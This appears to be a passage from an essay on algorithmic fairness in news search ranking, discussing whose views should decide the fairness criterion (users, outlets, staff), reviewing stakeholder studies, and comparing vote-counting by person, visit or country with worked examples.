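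Outlets would also have a conflict of interest. Suppose the six hospital articles came from six outlets, and each outlet voted for the criterion that gave its group the most exposure. The four national outlets would choose relevance and the two local ones would choose equal shares, so relevance would win by four votes to two. If each group had one vote instead, the result would be a tie. Someone would first have to decide whether to count votes by outlet or by group, which is close to the question that divides the count user from the equal-shares user.

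Read strictly, the third principle would give outlets the vote and exclude readers. *Who Should Decide?* describes two ways of being subject to a decision: facing penalties for disobeying, or receiving commands from an authority. If a search engine forbids outlets to split one story into several and demotes those that do, the outlets are subject to its rules in both ways. Readers face no such commands or penalties, and can ignore the order of the page or leave.

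The collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022) includes criticism of both the second and third principles. One contributor, David Miller, argues that theorists should look instead to democratic values, especially political equality and solidarity. *Who Should Decide?* likewise finds no principle that works everywhere, and argues that who should take part depends on the activity's purpose and local circumstances. For example, a university department might reasonably let all its members choose a new colleague, or leave the choice to a committee.

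This approach suits some news services better than others. If all citizens pay for a public broadcaster, those who never use its news feed have a good claim to a say in it. A commercial search engine could more reasonably let only its users vote, after hearing from outlets and people in the news. But the three users disagree partly because they have different ideas of what a news page is for. An operator who chose participants to suit one purpose could therefore favor one criterion before anyone voted.

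### What users, providers and staff say

If only users vote, outlets have to rely on them to consider outlets' interests. Sonboli, Smith and colleagues interviewed 30 students at an American university about recommenders for *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021). When asked how recommendations could be unfair, very few students said they had ever thought about fairness to providers, but after a short discussion, many said it was important to them. One had not thought much about it "from a seller's perspective" but could see that sellers and musicians without an established following were at a disadvantage.

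The answer therefore depends on when users are asked. A vote without discussion might mostly record what users want for themselves, and discussing the question first might lead them to give outlets more weight. But the students may have agreed with the interviewers partly out of politeness, and most were still unsure how fairness goals would change their own recommendations. Sonboli and colleagues do not claim that the results apply to the wider population.

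Smith (2025), in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, a doctoral dissertation, combines this study with four others, for a total of 102 participants. (It treats the students' interviews and the 2020 interviews by Smith, Fiesler and colleagues as one study, so the two papers are not independent evidence.)

| Participants | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Students who use recommenders | 30 | interviews |
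| Providers: six online creators and seven users of dating apps | 13 | four focus groups |
| Staff of Kiva, the nonprofit lending site | 23 | interviews |
| Staff at Spotify | 15 | interviews while testing a tool for choosing metrics |
| Experts on fairness or recommenders, from universities and companies | 21 | interviews |

The providers set goals for a platform they knew and designed metrics to test whether it met those goals. Smith considers this a promising way to involve the people affected but has not yet tried it on a working system. Providers don't always agree with each other, however. In one group, two participants argued about whether social media should allow AI-generated art.

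At Kiva, the researchers first tried to sort ideas of fairness by the group each one concerned, such as borrowers or lenders, but gave up because the ideas and groups did not match neatly. A panel with a seat for each group may therefore leave some ideas of fairness without a supporter. Smith also found that staff who build recommenders need more guidance on which groups to put first, but has not yet worked out how best to provide it.

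Staff views cannot simply replace those of users. For *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 people who work on recommenders and 20 who use them, focusing on Chinese platforms that sell local services such as meals and travel. The two groups approached fairness differently, and users thought practitioners' efforts on privacy and trustworthiness were inadequate. Chen and colleagues attribute such tensions partly to differences in power, goals and expectations.

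Even so, staff are often the easiest people to ask. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026), nine Kiva employees from five departments took part in three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions. They discussed three kinds of justice: fair results, fair procedures, and respectful treatment of the people involved. Each workshop agreed on three key indicators. The most popular were how many lenders returned and how often loans that were about to expire or nearly funded became fully funded. But the participants struggled to combine the indicators into one overall judgment, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others.

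One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets do with their stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders what was fair. Participants also discussed how photographs portray borrowers, because a clear picture of a smiling face could attract more money. People in the news may have a similar concern. The hospital's manager might care more about the photograph beside the top headline, which none of the three criteria covers, than about how much exposure each outlet gets.

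No lenders or borrowers took part, so Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues relied on staff to speak for both groups. The researchers had no access to lenders' details, for privacy reasons, and reaching borrowers around the world raised practical, linguistic and ethical difficulties. They also warn that inviting more people could increase existing inequalities if the most vocal or available people dominated.

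None of these studies were about news. They suggest that users may overlook providers until someone mentions them, and that staff and users see fairness differently. They cannot show how readers and outlets would disagree about the hospital page.

### Counting people, visits or countries

Once the operator has listed whose views count, it has to decide how much weight to give each of them. Baum describes how Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, learned from every conversation it had. Some people taught it to use vulgar language by talking to it repeatedly, although many others did not want this. Counting each person once might have prevented that. Another method is to count groups equally, as the US Senate does by giving every state two seats, whatever its population.

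Suppose 20 people in three countries use a search engine, and their preferences among fairness criteria differ between countries, as they did in the four-country survey of fairness metrics. The three users who prefer equal shares visit six times a day, and everyone else visits once a day. If each country has one vote, that vote goes to the criterion most of its users prefer.

| | Relevance | Count | Equal shares |
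|---|---|---|---|
| Users in country A | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Users in country B | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Users in country C | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| One vote per person | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| One vote per visit | 11 of 35 | 6 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| One vote per country | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Each method produces a different winner with more than half of the votes, so the operator could announce any of the three results as the majority's choice. This happens even though there is no majority cycle and nobody has changed their mind or voted tactically.

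One argument for counting visits is that frequent visitors see more of the rankings and may know the service better. But counting visits also gives more influence to anyone who can generate them, including outlets that send their readers to the site. A system that learns relevance from clicks also gives frequent visitors extra influence, usually without anyone choosing this as a voting rule.

The operator could also apply a separate criterion in each country. Country A would then get relevance, and B and C would get count, so 17 of the 20 users would have their first choice, compared with 11 if relevance applied everywhere. The three users who prefer equal shares would still not get theirs, and outlets with readers in several countries would have to deal with different rules.

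### Equal votes and small groups

One vote per person gives everyone's view of fairness equal weight and spares the operator from deciding which groups deserve extra votes. But a small group with lasting interests of its own can lose every time. If residents of the town with the hospital make up 2% of users, the other 98% can outvote them on every question about local news, even though the residents have far more at stake.

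Giving small countries or regions extra weight is a poor remedy. In the example, a user in country B has a quarter of a country's vote and a user in country A has a twelfth, so the user in B counts three times as much. Count wins although 14 of the 20 users prefer something else. The smallest group, the equal-shares users, gains nothing because its members live in different countries and are outnumbered in each. Baum points out that the results also depend on where the district boundaries are.

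Another option is to require more than a simple majority, which Goodin thinks can be right for major decisions and for protecting entrenched minorities. If a criterion needed the support of two-thirds of the 20 users, relevance would fail with 55% and the existing rule would stay. Keeping the existing rule helps a minority only if that rule already suits it. If the page currently sorts articles by relevance alone, local outlets would stay at 22.5% of the exposure.

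Goodin also argues that democracy should limit what a majority may decide, even in an ideal world. An operator could apply this idea by giving everyone one vote but setting a minimum share for local outlets. On the hospital page, a minimum of 24% would rule out sorting by relevance alone but still allow the pages nearest to all three criteria. Someone would have to set the minimum, and it would be useless if a majority could lower it at will. Still, it would protect local outlets directly, without making one reader's vote worth more than another's.

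Participants do not always want equal votes. In the food donation project, they gave the nonprofit's staff almost half of the votes on average. The staff ran the service every day, so participants had a reason to trust their judgment. It is harder to find a group of news readers with a similar claim. The town's residents know what the closure would mean for them, but the rule would apply to every news search, so their knowledge is a better reason to hear them before the vote than to give them extra votes.
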